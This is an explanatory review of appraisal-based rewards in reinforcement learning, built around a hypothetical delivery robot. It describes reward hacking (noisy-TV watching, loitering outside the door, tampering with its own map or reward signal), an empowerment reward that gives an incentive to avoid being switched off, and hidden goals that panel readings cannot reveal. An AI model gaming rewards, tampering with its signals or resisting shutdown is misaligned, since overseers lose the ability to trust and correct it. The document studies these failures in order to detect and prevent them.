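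In their own repair, Bhaskara and Wang train a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and they subtract that estimate from the bonus. On a random cell, the model's error is about equal to the estimate, so the bonus is close to zero. This brought the final error down to 1.86, but they tested it only in this grid.

Another repair rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared it with other bonuses in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. They added an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers, then measured how much of the space of positions and speeds the car explored:

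| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error on things the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last bonus in the table doesn't reward the agent for watching leaves move, because the agent's actions don't move them. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this bonus still fails when the noise comes from a TV and the agent holds the remote control. The agent's actions also triggered the noise in MountainCar.

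Rewarding disagreement between models works because models trained on the same noise all settle on the same average and stop disagreeing. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) added a noisy TV that the agent could trigger to three grid-world tasks. Methods based on disagreement kept succeeding, while the others almost stopped succeeding. In MountainCar, though, disagreement lost about a third of its coverage.

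Protection against noise can also reduce performance when there is no noise. The improvement bonus had the best coverage in noisy MountainCar but was well behind two of its rivals in the clean version. In one of Joseph and colleagues' clean grid worlds, a method with no protection succeeded about twice as often as theirs. Rewarding improvement may also create a new way to game the reward. The simplest version is based only on the latest step and ignores what the model has forgotten elsewhere, so in principle an agent could earn the same reward again by forgetting something and relearning it.

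*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the TV as reward hacking. That seems right, because prediction error is a proxy for how much the agent can learn. An agent watching the TV earns a high reward for prediction error while learning nothing.

An agent can game some appraisal formulas without any noise. The novelty variable that Prasad and colleagues use measures how decisive the agent is. If a designer rewarded this variable, the agent could push it close to 1 by almost always choosing the same action in a given situation, even in a corridor it had crossed a thousand times.

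### Expectedness: the dark room

Rewarding an agent for *expected* events would stop it from watching noisy TVs, but it might then look for somewhere dull and stay there. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem. It began as an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss why, if animals minimise surprise, they don't find a dark, unchanging room and never leave.

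Engineers have built agents that minimise surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave an agent this reward at each step:

r = log p(s)

Here p(s) is the estimated probability of the current state, based on the states the agent has seen so far in the episode. Suppose the delivery robot has spent 90% of its time in a charging cupboard and 1% in the corridor. Another step in the cupboard earns a reward of log 0.9, or about −0.1, and a step into the corridor earns log 0.01, or about −4.6. The robot therefore seems to get more reward by staying in the cupboard.

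Yet these agents learned useful skills. In *Tetris*, the agent reached near-perfect play with no deaths, though it received no reward for clearing rows or surviving. Blocks keep falling whatever the agent does, so it can keep the board looking familiar only by clearing them. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in scenes from *Doom*, and simulated humanoids fell less often. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly in the same environments. They built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and the humanoids jumped off cliffs.

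These worlds, by contrast, are unstable. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy of an agent's states (how varied they were) with the entropy produced by acting at random. In one *Doom* scene, the surprise-minimising agent reduced entropy by 43.1, and a novelty-seeking agent hardly changed it because the scene was already chaotic. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the surprise-minimising agent reduced entropy by only 2.9, while the novelty-seeking agent raised it by 17.2. The researchers expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, and they acknowledge that it may produce trivial behaviour in a static world.

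Even in an unstable world, the agent may seek a "dark room", a place where little changes. In one task, enemies chased the agent through a haunted house, and the best solution was to reach a room they could not enter. The agent found it only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new states. Hiding there was right because the task was to escape. A delivery robot that hid from a busy office in the charging cupboard would find the same calm but fail to make its deliveries.

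Defenders of the free-energy principle reply that surprise depends on what an agent expects. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, most agents would find being shut in a dark room highly surprising, because evolution and experience have given them other expectations, including an aversion to dehydration. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* responds similarly to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had revived the objection. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that an agent minimising prediction error over the long term will take curious actions that lead it out of the room.

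These are good replies about animals, but they don't help an engineer much. Evolution has already filled an animal's expectations with things it needs. An engineer would have to make the robot "expect" to be delivering parcels, which is the same as giving it that goal. If the engineer defined the expectation as "a barcode scan every ten minutes", the robot could satisfy it by scanning parcels and driving away with them, as it could under the original reward.

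Berseth and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour also depends strongly on what its sensors let it observe, since that determines what can surprise it. A robot rewarded for avoiding surprise could switch off its own camera, if it were able to, which would have the same effect as staying in a dark room.

### Coping potential: hoarding options

Coping potential is about what the agent can change, and the closest standard measure is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). It measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future:

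empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is a sequence of actions of fixed length, and S′ is the state the agent ends up in. I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much you learn about the final state by knowing which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment in bits is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. If the robot can reach eight places in five steps, its empowerment is 3 bits. In a dead end with two reachable places it is 1 bit, and in a locked cupboard it is 0.

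As a read-out, empowerment measures coping much better than familiarity or the share of threats in view, because it falls when a door is locked behind the robot. A TV that changes channel at random doesn't raise it, since the robot's actions don't affect the picture. But the robot can game empowerment when it is used as a reward. Suppose the robot finds a TV with a keypad and 1,000 channels. If the picture counts as part of the state, one press gives the robot log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of empowerment, far more than any junction in the building.

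Doing the job can also reduce the robot's options. Once it hands over a parcel, it can no longer choose where that parcel goes. When someone switches the robot off, its empowerment falls to zero. A reward for empowerment would therefore encourage the robot to keep parcels, wait at junctions and avoid being switched off. These incentives follow from the definition of empowerment, but whether a trained robot would learn to do these things depends on how large the reward is and what other rewards it receives.

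*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect some of this even without a coping reward. It defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average value an optimal agent could get from it across many possible reward functions. It proves that in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states with more power.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor that leads left to one room and right to a hall with three rooms. It must choose a room and stay there, and only its long-run reward matters. If each room's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution, the best room is on the right three times out of four. So for most sets of rewards the robot should turn right, even though none of them includes a reward for having options or control.

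The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The agent behaves optimally in a world with a finite number of states, which it can observe fully. The world also has a particular kind of symmetry, so that the options on one side include a copy of those on the other. "Most" refers to all the ways of assigning rewards to states, but a designer picks one, and not at random. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimal behaviour for many kinds of agent, but neither paper shows that a given trained robot will seek power.

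A coping reward makes these theorems mostly unnecessary. In the example, a robot whose best room is on the left turns left, because options are useful to it only for what they lead to. With a large enough bonus for having options, it would turn right anyway. Designers could cap the bonus so that anything above 2 bits earned nothing extra. That would remove the reason to keep collecting options, but the robot would still lose reward if it were switched off.

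### Coping potential: looking the other way

A simpler formula for coping potential can fail in the opposite way, with the reading rising while the agent's control stays the same or shrinks. The formula in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, for example, depends only on how many of the threats are in view. An agent that sees two of four threats can raise its reading from 0.5 to 1 by turning until it sees none, even though the threats have not moved and it can no longer see them coming.

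Moving to a safe distance would also raise the reading to 1, so the agent earns the same reward for escaping a threat as for looking away from it. Looking away takes only a turn or two, while escaping may take many steps. Whether the agent settles on looking away depends partly on the collisions that follow. If an unseen obstacle soon hits it, and the collision penalty exceeds the coping bonus, training will discourage the habit. If collisions are rare or the penalty is small, it may not. The result resembles denial in EMA, except that the agent avoids the evidence instead of changing its beliefs.

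The obvious fix is to give the robot a memory and count nearby threats it has seen recently, even if they are out of view. The robot would then gain nothing by turning away from a trolley. But it could still avoid finding out about trolleys by never looking down busy corridors. Treating every unseen area as possibly dangerous would prevent this, but it would also penalise the robot in every unfamiliar corridor, including the ones it needs to search. Designers can count the true threats directly in a simulator, but usually not in a real building.

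### Relevance: waiting outside the door

In the 2011 formula from Sequeira's group, relevance is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance to the goal, so rewarding relevance gives an agent more the closer it gets. Suppose the delivery robot receives this reward at every step, based on the square it is on after moving. Reaching the recipient earns 1 extra point and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9.

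When the robot is one step from the recipient, it has two main choices:

- If it finishes, it earns 1 for the delivery and 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 for relevance, a total of 2.
- If it waits where it is forever, it earns 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 at every step, a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

Waiting for a while and then finishing is no better than waiting forever. If the robot waits k steps before finishing, its total is 5 − 3 × 0.9ᵏ, which is 2 with no waiting and 2.3 with one step, and rises towards 5 as k grows. The best plan is therefore never to deliver the parcel. Forbidding the robot to stand still doesn't help either, because pacing between one and two squares from the door is worth about 4.1.

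The designer can try to fix this by making the bonus smaller. With a weight of w on relevance, waiting earns 5w and finishing earns 1 + w, so finishing earns more if w is below 0.25. But that limit depends on the discount. At a discount of 0.99, waiting earns 50w and the limit drops to about 0.02, so a weight that is safe at a lower discount can make the robot wait instead of finishing.

An incentive to prolong the episode isn't always harmful. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough for an agent to get a high score in the Atari game *Breakout*, where surviving longer also means scoring more. An agent that gets a negative reward at each step tries to end the game as soon as possible.

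A designer might also let the robot's future rewards carry over into the next episode, so that finishing one doesn't end them. This can create another loop. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way could find a reward near the start of a game, deliberately lose, and collect it again. The delivery robot could likewise keep serving the nearest office. A better-known fix is shaping that rewards progress toward the goal and penalizes moving away from it, which removes the incentive to delay finishing.

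An agent that computes relevance from the size of the temporal-difference error can keep earning a relevance reward from events it can't learn to predict. Suppose a robot keeps trying a door that opens at random half the time, and going through it earns 1 point. The robot learns to expect 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 on every attempt, however long it practises. A reward for the size of the error would keep bringing it back to the door, much as the noisy TV keeps a curious agent watching. This would happen even if going through the door lost the robot 1 point, because relevance covers events that matter for better or worse.

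### Goal congruence: changing the signal

A reward for goal congruence measured by distance can make a robot loiter, just as a reward for relevance can. The signed temporal-difference error is harder to exploit. If the robot leaves a spot with a value of 0.9 for one with a value of 0.4 and then returns, its errors are −0.5 and +0.5 (ignoring the discount), which cancel out. But if the designer rewards only the positive errors, as a bonus for "joy", the robot earns 0.5 every time it leaves and returns.

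More seriously, the agent may be able to alter the signal itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. The agent can program the box to change its own observations, including its reward. They ask whether four kinds of ideal agent, with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

They argue that an agent that maximises reward would set the box to show the highest reward at every step. An agent that seeks a particular goal would set it to show that goal achieved, and one that seeks correct predictions would set it to show something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its surroundings would leave the box alone, because the box would cut it off from anything new.

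An agent with a delusion box, which lets it control its own observations, can easily fake the appraisals of congruence and expectedness, but novelty is harder to fake. A simple curiosity reward based on prediction error is still open to gaming. If the box could produce random pictures, the agent could keep earning reward by watching them, as in the noisy TV problem.

This argument is about ideal agents. A real robot would need both access to its signal and some way to discover that changing it increases its reward. Permission to edit its map may be enough access. The robot could move the recipient's office to its own position on the map, which would reduce its measured distance to the goal to zero. Designers can keep the map and the reward calculation on a separate computer that the robot can't write to, but the inputs are harder to protect because they come from cameras and scanners that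 the robot can point at the wrong thing.

### More openings, or easier ones to see?

An agent can game a reward even if it contains no appraisals. The delivery robot can scan a parcel at the door and keep it, whether or not it gets a bonus for novelty. Adding an appraisal to the reward doesn't prevent this, and it usually gives the agent at least one more way to game the reward. For example, the robot that waits outside the door would have no reason to wait if it were rewarded only for deliveries.

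Adding terms to a reward doesn't always give the agent more ways to game it, because one term can counteract another. For example, the surprise-minimising agent in the haunted house needed a novelty bonus to find the safe room. But the designer has to balance the terms, and the loitering example shows that changing only the discount can make a safe balance unsafe.

Appraisals could still be worth having if they made failures easier to see. Here is what an observer would find on the robot's panel in each case:

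| What the robot does | Reading on the panel | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a noisy TV | High novelty | Its predictions don't improve |
| Stays in a cupboard | High expectedness | It makes no deliveries |
| Turns away from a trolley | High coping potential | A ceiling camera shows the trolley behind it |
| Waits outside the door | High relevance | It makes no deliveries |
| Moves the office on its map | High goal congruence | The office is somewhere else |

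Every reading on the panel looks good, as expected, because the robot was rewarded for making the readings high. The evidence of failure comes from outside the panel, such as from a count of deliveries or a camera the robot doesn't control.

Keeping the terms separate does help explain a failure once someone has noticed it. An observer who sees only that the waiting robot expects a total of 5 might think it is doing well, but if they can also see that 5 comes from relevance and 0 from deliveries, they can tell what is wrong and which term to change. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues' agent estimated its future game points and its future novelty bonus separately. The estimate of game points helped them see that the agent had started playing with skulls after collecting every point it could reliably get.

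The observer needs the separate numbers for this, but the designer doesn't have to reward the agent for them. The designer could compute relevance, show it on the panel and leave it out of the reward, so the robot would have no reason to loiter. But some agents never get started without a bonus, like the ones in the nine-room maze that never found the goal. For those agents, the designer has to accept the extra chance of gaming, at least during training, and check the bonus against a delivery count that the robot can't tamper with.

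## Does changing an appraisal setting correct what an agent does?

An engineer who finds the delivery robot waiting outside the recipient's door can remove relevance from its reward, but the robot has already learned to wait and may keep waiting. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that gave agents bad habits by changing one setting at a time, then changed the setting back.

### Seven settings in one agent

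Hari Prasad tested this in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the agent with six appraisal variables described earlier. The agent learns in small grid worlds with PPO, a standard algorithm. Prasad gave it seven conditions named after psychological disorders, each produced by changing one setting, and tested each at four strengths. Prasad chose a main measure for each condition in advance. The study used 1,375 training runs, with 10 random seeds for most settings and 30 for anxiety.

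| Condition | What the setting does | Main measure | Ordinary agent | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalises low coping potential | Choice of the risky, high-value goal | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalises high coping potential | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Checking | Pays for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Depression | Charges for each move forward | Share of actions that move forward | 0.81 | 0.00 |
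| Addiction | Pays for standing on a "drug" square | Share of time on that square | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Impulsivity | Makes later reward count for less | Choice of a small, near reward | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Trauma | Gives a shock on the short route | Distance from the shock | 2.20 | 5.76 |

Only the anxiety and mania settings act through appraisals. Four of the others change the reward directly, and impulsivity changes the discount. The agent's critic receives the appraisals in every case, but the depression result, for example, would still be evidence about the penalty for moving even if the agent had no appraisals.

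In the anxiety test, each agent chose between two equally distant goals. The more valuable one was at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and the other was worth 15% as much but had an open approach. With the strongest penalty, the agents always gave up the valuable goal but still reached the safe one, so they had become more cautious without becoming less capable.

The drop from 0.73 slightly overstates the effect, because that figure is for an agent without appraisals. An agent with appraisals but no penalty chose the risky goal 53% of the time. The rate was 60% for an agent whose critic received random numbers in place of appraisals, and 100% for one with an RND novelty bonus. None of these four controls avoided the risky goal as the anxious agents did.

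The anxious agents looked away from the lava and also stayed farther from it. Their average distance was 6.64, compared with 4.99 for the agent with appraisals and no penalty.

### Does the penalty have to track the situation?

To test whether any penalty of that size would make an agent timid, Prasad kept the strongest weight but corrupted the coping reading used in the penalty. One version shuffled readings between situations, another used random numbers, and a third used a different appraisal. Agents with corrupted readings avoided the risky route at most 20% of the time, compared with 100% for agents with the correct reading, and the corrupted agents' average distance from the lava fell to between 3.0 and 3.5.

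This is good evidence that the content of the reading mattered, at least in this task. It is stronger than most evidence from human studies because the experiment changed only the reading. The same test gave a weaker result for mania. In a narrow corridor, the test showed no effect for either condition because the agents had no room to move away from the lava.

The anxiety setting also had no effect in a 3D world with a different kind of neural network. The untreated agent already took the safe route every time, so a penalty couldn't make it more cautious. The effects of the depression and addiction settings did carry over to the 3D world, but neither setting acts through appraisals. So all the evidence that an appraisal setting can change behaviour comes from grid worlds.

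### The certainty penalty that reduced checking

Prasad first tried to produce compulsive checking by penalising appraisals of low certainty, presumably expecting that an agent penalised for doubt would keep checking. Instead, the agent checked less than before.

Because "certainty" in this agent measures decisiveness, the penalty rewarded the agent for being decisive, and a decisive agent has little reason to go back and look again. The setting the designer changed had the right name, but its formula made it the wrong one to change.

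The second attempt dropped the appraisal and rewarded the agent for returning to a checkpoint. Below a certain size the agent ignored the bonus, and above it the agent returned to the checkpoint endlessly and never finished the task. The version that worked halved the bonus on each return, which limited the total bonus in an episode. Checking then rose gradually with the size of the initial bonus. An engineer could use this to make a behaviour adjustable, but would first have to know which behaviour to reward.

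### What happened when the settings were removed

Prasad trained the most severely affected agents further, with the setting either still on or removed, using five seeds for each condition.

| Condition | Measure | Setting kept | Setting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Checking | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Addiction | Share of time on the drug square | 0.68 | 0.00 |
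| Depression | Share of actions that move forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | Choice of the risky goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Trauma | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Impulsivity | Choice of the large, far reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Mania, checking and addiction disappeared. Anxiety and trauma mostly remained, depression improved a little, and impulsivity didn't improve. Five seeds is a small sample. The 0.20 for anxiety has a margin of error of 0.39, which is what you would get if one agent recovered completely and the other four didn't recover at all.

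Anxiety and mania come from opposite penalties on the same variable, so the choice of variable can't explain why mania was reversible and anxiety wasn't. The difference comes from what the agent experiences after the penalty is removed. A manic agent keeps going near lava. Without the penalty for feeling safe, each death lowers its reward with nothing to offset the loss, so it learns to stay away. An anxious agent keeps taking the safe route for a small reward, so it never finds out that the risky route no longer carries a penalty.

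Suppose the delivery robot used to lose points whenever it saw cleaning trolleys in the main corridor, and it learned to take a long way round. An engineer removes the penalty. The main corridor is now worth 0.9 points, but the robot still estimates it at 0.3, and the long way is worth 0.6. So the robot takes the long way and gets no new data to correct its estimate for the main corridor.

Random exploration would eventually help, but it might take a very long time. If the robot must take five steps in a row down the main corridor, and has a 5% chance of taking each one against its habit, it will get through on about one attempt in 3 million.

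Agents can also pick up bad habits quickly. When Prasad started with healthy agents and turned the settings on, a quarter of the usual training produced anxiety and trauma at almost full strength. If an engineer briefly tries out a penalty, the robot could stay cautious long after the penalty is deleted.

### Exposure

Prasad's next treatment copied exposure therapy, in which a person faces something they fear and learns that it is survivable. Rewarding the agent for reaching the feared route failed because the agent never went there to receive the reward. Penalising the safe route worked, with the penalty fading to zero during training. Afterwards, in the original environment with no penalties, the anxious agents chose the risky goal 93% of the time and the traumatised agents took the short route 90% of the time.

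The treated agents chose the risky goal more often than agents that had never been anxious (53% or 73%, depending on the control). That is probably an improvement in this task, since the risky goal is worth much more, but the treatment did not restore the agents' original behavior.

To use exposure, the engineer also has to notice which route the robot avoids and be sure that the route is now safe. If a robot avoids the edge of a loading bay because the drop is still dangerous, the same treatment would let it fall. Exposure was tested only on anxiety and trauma, so it is unknown whether something similar would reverse impulsivity.

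### Shaping that leaves the best behaviour alone

Prasad's settings were meant to distort behaviour. A designer who only wants appraisals to help an agent learn can add them to the reward in a way that leaves its best behaviour unchanged. This is potential-based shaping:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ (phi) assigns each state a number called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of its usual reward, where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which behaviour is optimal. They also proved that any other added reward might change it, so a designer would need to know more about the environment to rule that out.

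In the proof, the potentials cancel because each step adds the potential of the state the agent enters and the next step subtracts it. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), the total after T steps is γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). The agent's actions don't affect the start term, and the end term shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the agent can't gain extra reward by going in circles.

Without this cancellation, it sometimes can. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

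The loitering robot from earlier shows how the repair works. The robot is one step from the recipient, a delivery is worth 1, and the discount is 0.9. The potential is 1 / (1 + distance), which is 0.5 where the robot is standing, and it is set to zero when the episode ends.

- If the robot waits, it gets 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 at every step, for a total of −0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.5.
- If it finishes, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

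Finishing is better than waiting by 1 point, the same gap as without any bonus, where finishing earns 1 and waiting earns 0. When the agent received the relevance bonus at every step, waiting was better by 3 points.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a potential of zero at the end of the episode as a condition of the guarantee. Suppose the robot can also end the episode by tipping over where it stands. If the potential stayed at 0.5, tipping over would lower its total reward by only 0.05, and the robot would choose that over waiting, though neither delivers anything. With a final potential of zero, tipping over and waiting both lower the total by 0.5.

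Distance to the goal can serve as a potential because it depends only on where the robot is, but certainty in Prasad's agent can't safely do so because it depends on the agent's own changing action probabilities. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that potentials may change over time if each step uses the right version of them, but that this doesn't provide a guarantee for the original task when they depend on the learner's internal state.

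Researchers have extended the idea in several ways. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives methods for converting other bonuses, including curiosity, into a potential-like form. *BAMDP Shaping* proves that potentials based on what the agent has learned resist reward hacking if they only rise and have an upper limit, like the share of the building the robot has explored. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a simpler, earlier method that fades the bonus out by the end of training.

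These guarantees concern the best possible behaviour, not how an agent learns it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms barely sped up a humanoid robot's learning, although they were less sensitive than ordinary bonuses to the size of their weights.

Potential-based shaping can't correct a robot's goals, because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. If a robot is rewarded for barcode scans, its best plan after shaping is still to scan the parcel and keep it. Shaping can also make inspection harder, because it lowers the value of every state by that state's potential. The value of a corridor with a potential of 0.5 would fall from 0.3 to −0.2. An observer who defines fear as negative value, as Jacobs and colleagues do, would conclude that the robot had become afraid of the corridor.

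### Rewards with a set point

Another approach is to reward an appraisal only until it reaches a suitable level. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a theory in which an animal has a preferred internal state, or set point. Its "drive" is its distance from that point, and its reward is the reduction in drive. Food is therefore rewarding when the animal is hungry but a penalty once it is full.

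Suppose the robot's set point for coping potential is 0.7. Raising the reading from 0.4 to 0.7 earns a reward of 0.3, and raising it further to 1.0 loses 0.3, so the robot has no reason to keep more options open than it needs. But a robot at 1.0 can earn 0.3 by making itself less able to cope, for example by driving towards the trolleys. A one-sided version is better for coping. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) discusses such a version, in which an agent above the threshold gains nothing by returning to it.

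A set-point reward limits how much an agent can earn by gaming it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested such a reward with an agent that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent had three "needs" that grew over time, and it earned reward by reducing them. This reward could total at most 0.75 per episode. Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all its needs to zero.

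Only 2 of 80 agents learned the task when the reset action was available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Giving up on the task was a bad choice even by the agents' own reward, because they earned about 0.7 per episode when they could have earned more than 1.4, on every layout Metoyer checked, by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal.

Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that an agent acting almost at random presses the reset often enough to collect nearly all of the 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. With a penalty of 0.1 points per press, agents again solved the task in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 they did so in only 3. In one comparison, agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with resettable needs solved it in 1 of 20.

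Capping the reward can therefore remove an agent's incentive to abandon its task without preventing it from doing so. The delivery robot would have an equivalent of the reset action if it had permission to write to its own coping reading. A designer who uses a set point should still withhold that permission or penalize its use.

### Modulators

Designers can also use an appraisal as a modulator without including it in the reward. Animals seem to have something similar. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes high-arousal states in which an animal explores more and learns faster, and treats moods as regulators of this kind.

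A modulator can still change what an agent learns. Suppose a door on a robot's route is open half the time, and going through it is worth 1 point. If the robot learns equally fast from good and bad results, its estimate of the door's value settles at about 0.5. Now suppose finding the door locked lowers the robot's coping reading, and a low reading makes it learn three times as fast from that result. The estimate then settles at about 0.25. If another route is worth 0.4, the robot will stop using the door. Switching the modulator off won't make the robot use the door again, because it is no longer collecting evidence about the door.

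The closest experimental example is the impulsivity experiment in Prasad's study, which changed the discount and left the rewards alone. The agent could take 0.5 points about 3 steps away or 1 point about 9 steps away. The far reward is worth more than the near one at a discount of 0.99 (0.91 against 0.49) but less at 0.8 (0.13 against 0.26). All the agents trained at 0.8 took the near reward. After agents had trained at a stronger impulsivity setting, restoring the discount to 0.99 didn't bring back any choices of the far reward.

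Changing ordinary learning settings can also have large effects, even when the reward stays the same. One of Prasad's untreated agents spun on the spot instead of crossing a room with moving obstacles, until a higher learning rate and more exploration got it moving. In Metoyer's task, a standard step that rescales each batch of learning signals allowed 11 of 20 agents to succeed on the task reward alone, while none succeeded without it. But when the needs were added and grew quickly, the same step led 27 of 60 agents to keep picking up and dropping the key, which none did without it.

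Modulators could also help with avoidance. If the robot that needs five unusual steps in a row took each with a probability of 20% instead of 5%, it would get through on about one attempt in 3,000. But if a low coping reading makes the robot explore less, it will stick most closely to its habits in the places where it most needs new evidence.

### What a usable control needs

An engineer who wants to correct a robot by changing an appraisal setting needs the effect to be predictable, local and reversible.

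The effect of changing a setting can be hard for an engineer to estimate in advance. Prasad's strongest mania setting produced a death rate of 1.00 in two grid worlds, 0.70 in a third and 0.00 in a fourth, so a result from one environment may help little in predicting the result in another. Effects can also be abrupt. In one world, raising the penalty for moving from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the share of forward moves from 0.76 to 0.01. Prasad describes all seven responses as graded, but the one for depression looks closer to all-or-nothing.

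An effect is local if it changes the intended behaviour and little else. The seven settings had fairly local effects when changed one at a time, since each mostly affected its own main measure, but they interacted when combined. Mania alone gave a death rate of 0.70 or more at its two strongest levels, but adding even moderate impulsivity cut the rate to zero, apparently because reaching the lava takes several steps of planning. Removing only the impulsivity from such an agent would therefore make it far more likely to die.

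Set-point rewards can interact in the same way. Yoshida and colleagues note that a large unmet need can weaken the reward for meeting another. If drive is the straight-line distance from the set point, reducing one need from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 1 when a second need is at 0, but only 0.53 when the second need is at 4.

Reversibility is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. Prasad compared the agents' internal representations of the same scenes with those of a healthy agent, on a scale where 1 means identical. Checking (0.56) and mania (0.75) changed the representations most but were reversible, while anxiety (0.87) changed them least but mostly persisted. A small internal change is therefore not always easy to undo.

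The surest way to reverse a change is to save a copy of the agent first and go back to it, but this loses whatever the agent has learned since. The engineer can instead switch learning off while changing the setting. If a low coping reading only makes the robot drive slowly, and the robot isn't learning, restoring the reading restores its speed. Steering a language model can be undone in the same way, because it changes the model's internal activity but not its trained weights.

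## Do appraisal readings show what an agent values?

Suppose two delivery robots stop at the same locked door. One wants the parcel to reach its recipient, and the other wants to avoid a reprimand from the dispatcher for a late delivery. Both robots' appraisal readings correctly show high relevance, low expectedness and low coping potential. Someone looking at these readings can't tell which robot has which goal, although the two would treat an untracked parcel very differently.

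Better formulas would not solve this problem, because the readings are already accurate.

### Many goals fit the same readings

An appraisal reading depends on both the situation and the goal:

reading = f(s, G)

Here, s is the situation as the agent understands it and G is its goal. An observer who knows the reading and the situation can rule out any goal that would have produced a different reading, but every other goal remains possible.

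Many goals can produce the same appraisal readings. Three readings that can each be high or low give eight patterns, so if an observer starts with 1,000 possible goals, at least one pattern must fit 125 or more of them. The observer would need at least four situations to separate all 1,000, because three give only 8³ = 512 combinations. Four would be enough only if every pair of goals produced different readings in at least one situation.

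Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, has the same difficulty. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because no action would earn more than any other. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping also leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

Appraisals can remove some of this ambiguity. If a designer doubles every reward, the temporal-difference errors double too, so a display of joy or distress based on them reveals something that the best behaviour doesn't. But these errors can't reveal shaping. Once the agent has learned the shaped values, each state's value is lower by its potential Φ, so the new error is:

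r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

The potentials cancel, which leaves r + γV(s′) − V(s), the error the agent would have had without shaping.

An inspector can usually accept that. The two robots are a more serious case because their goals favour the same behaviour at this door on an ordinary day, but different behaviour in other situations.

### Separating the two robots

The inspector can look for situations in which delivering the parcel and avoiding a reprimand come apart:

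| Situation | Robot that wants the parcel delivered | Robot that wants to avoid a reprimand |
|---|---|---|
| The door is locked on an ordinary day | Relevant, hinders its goal | Relevant, hinders its goal |
| The door is locked, but the dispatcher has promised not to complain today | Relevant, hinders its goal | Irrelevant |
| The parcel is still on board, but the computer records it as delivered | Irrelevant, or hinders its goal if the recipient stops waiting | Relevant, helps its goal |

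Suppose the inspector believes that 90% of robots want to deliver and 10% want to avoid reprimands. A locked door on an ordinary day doesn't change those figures, because both kinds of robot give the same readings. Now suppose that on the day without complaints, 5% of the robots that want to deliver and 90% of those that want to avoid reprimands give a low relevance reading at a locked door. If a robot's reading is low, the probability that it wants to avoid reprimands rises from 10% to about 67%. A second low reading in an independent test raises it to about 97%.

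This works only if the robot believes the dispatcher's promise. A robot that wants to avoid reprimands and expects complaints tomorrow would still find the door relevant today, and the inspector could mistake it for a robot that cares about the parcel.

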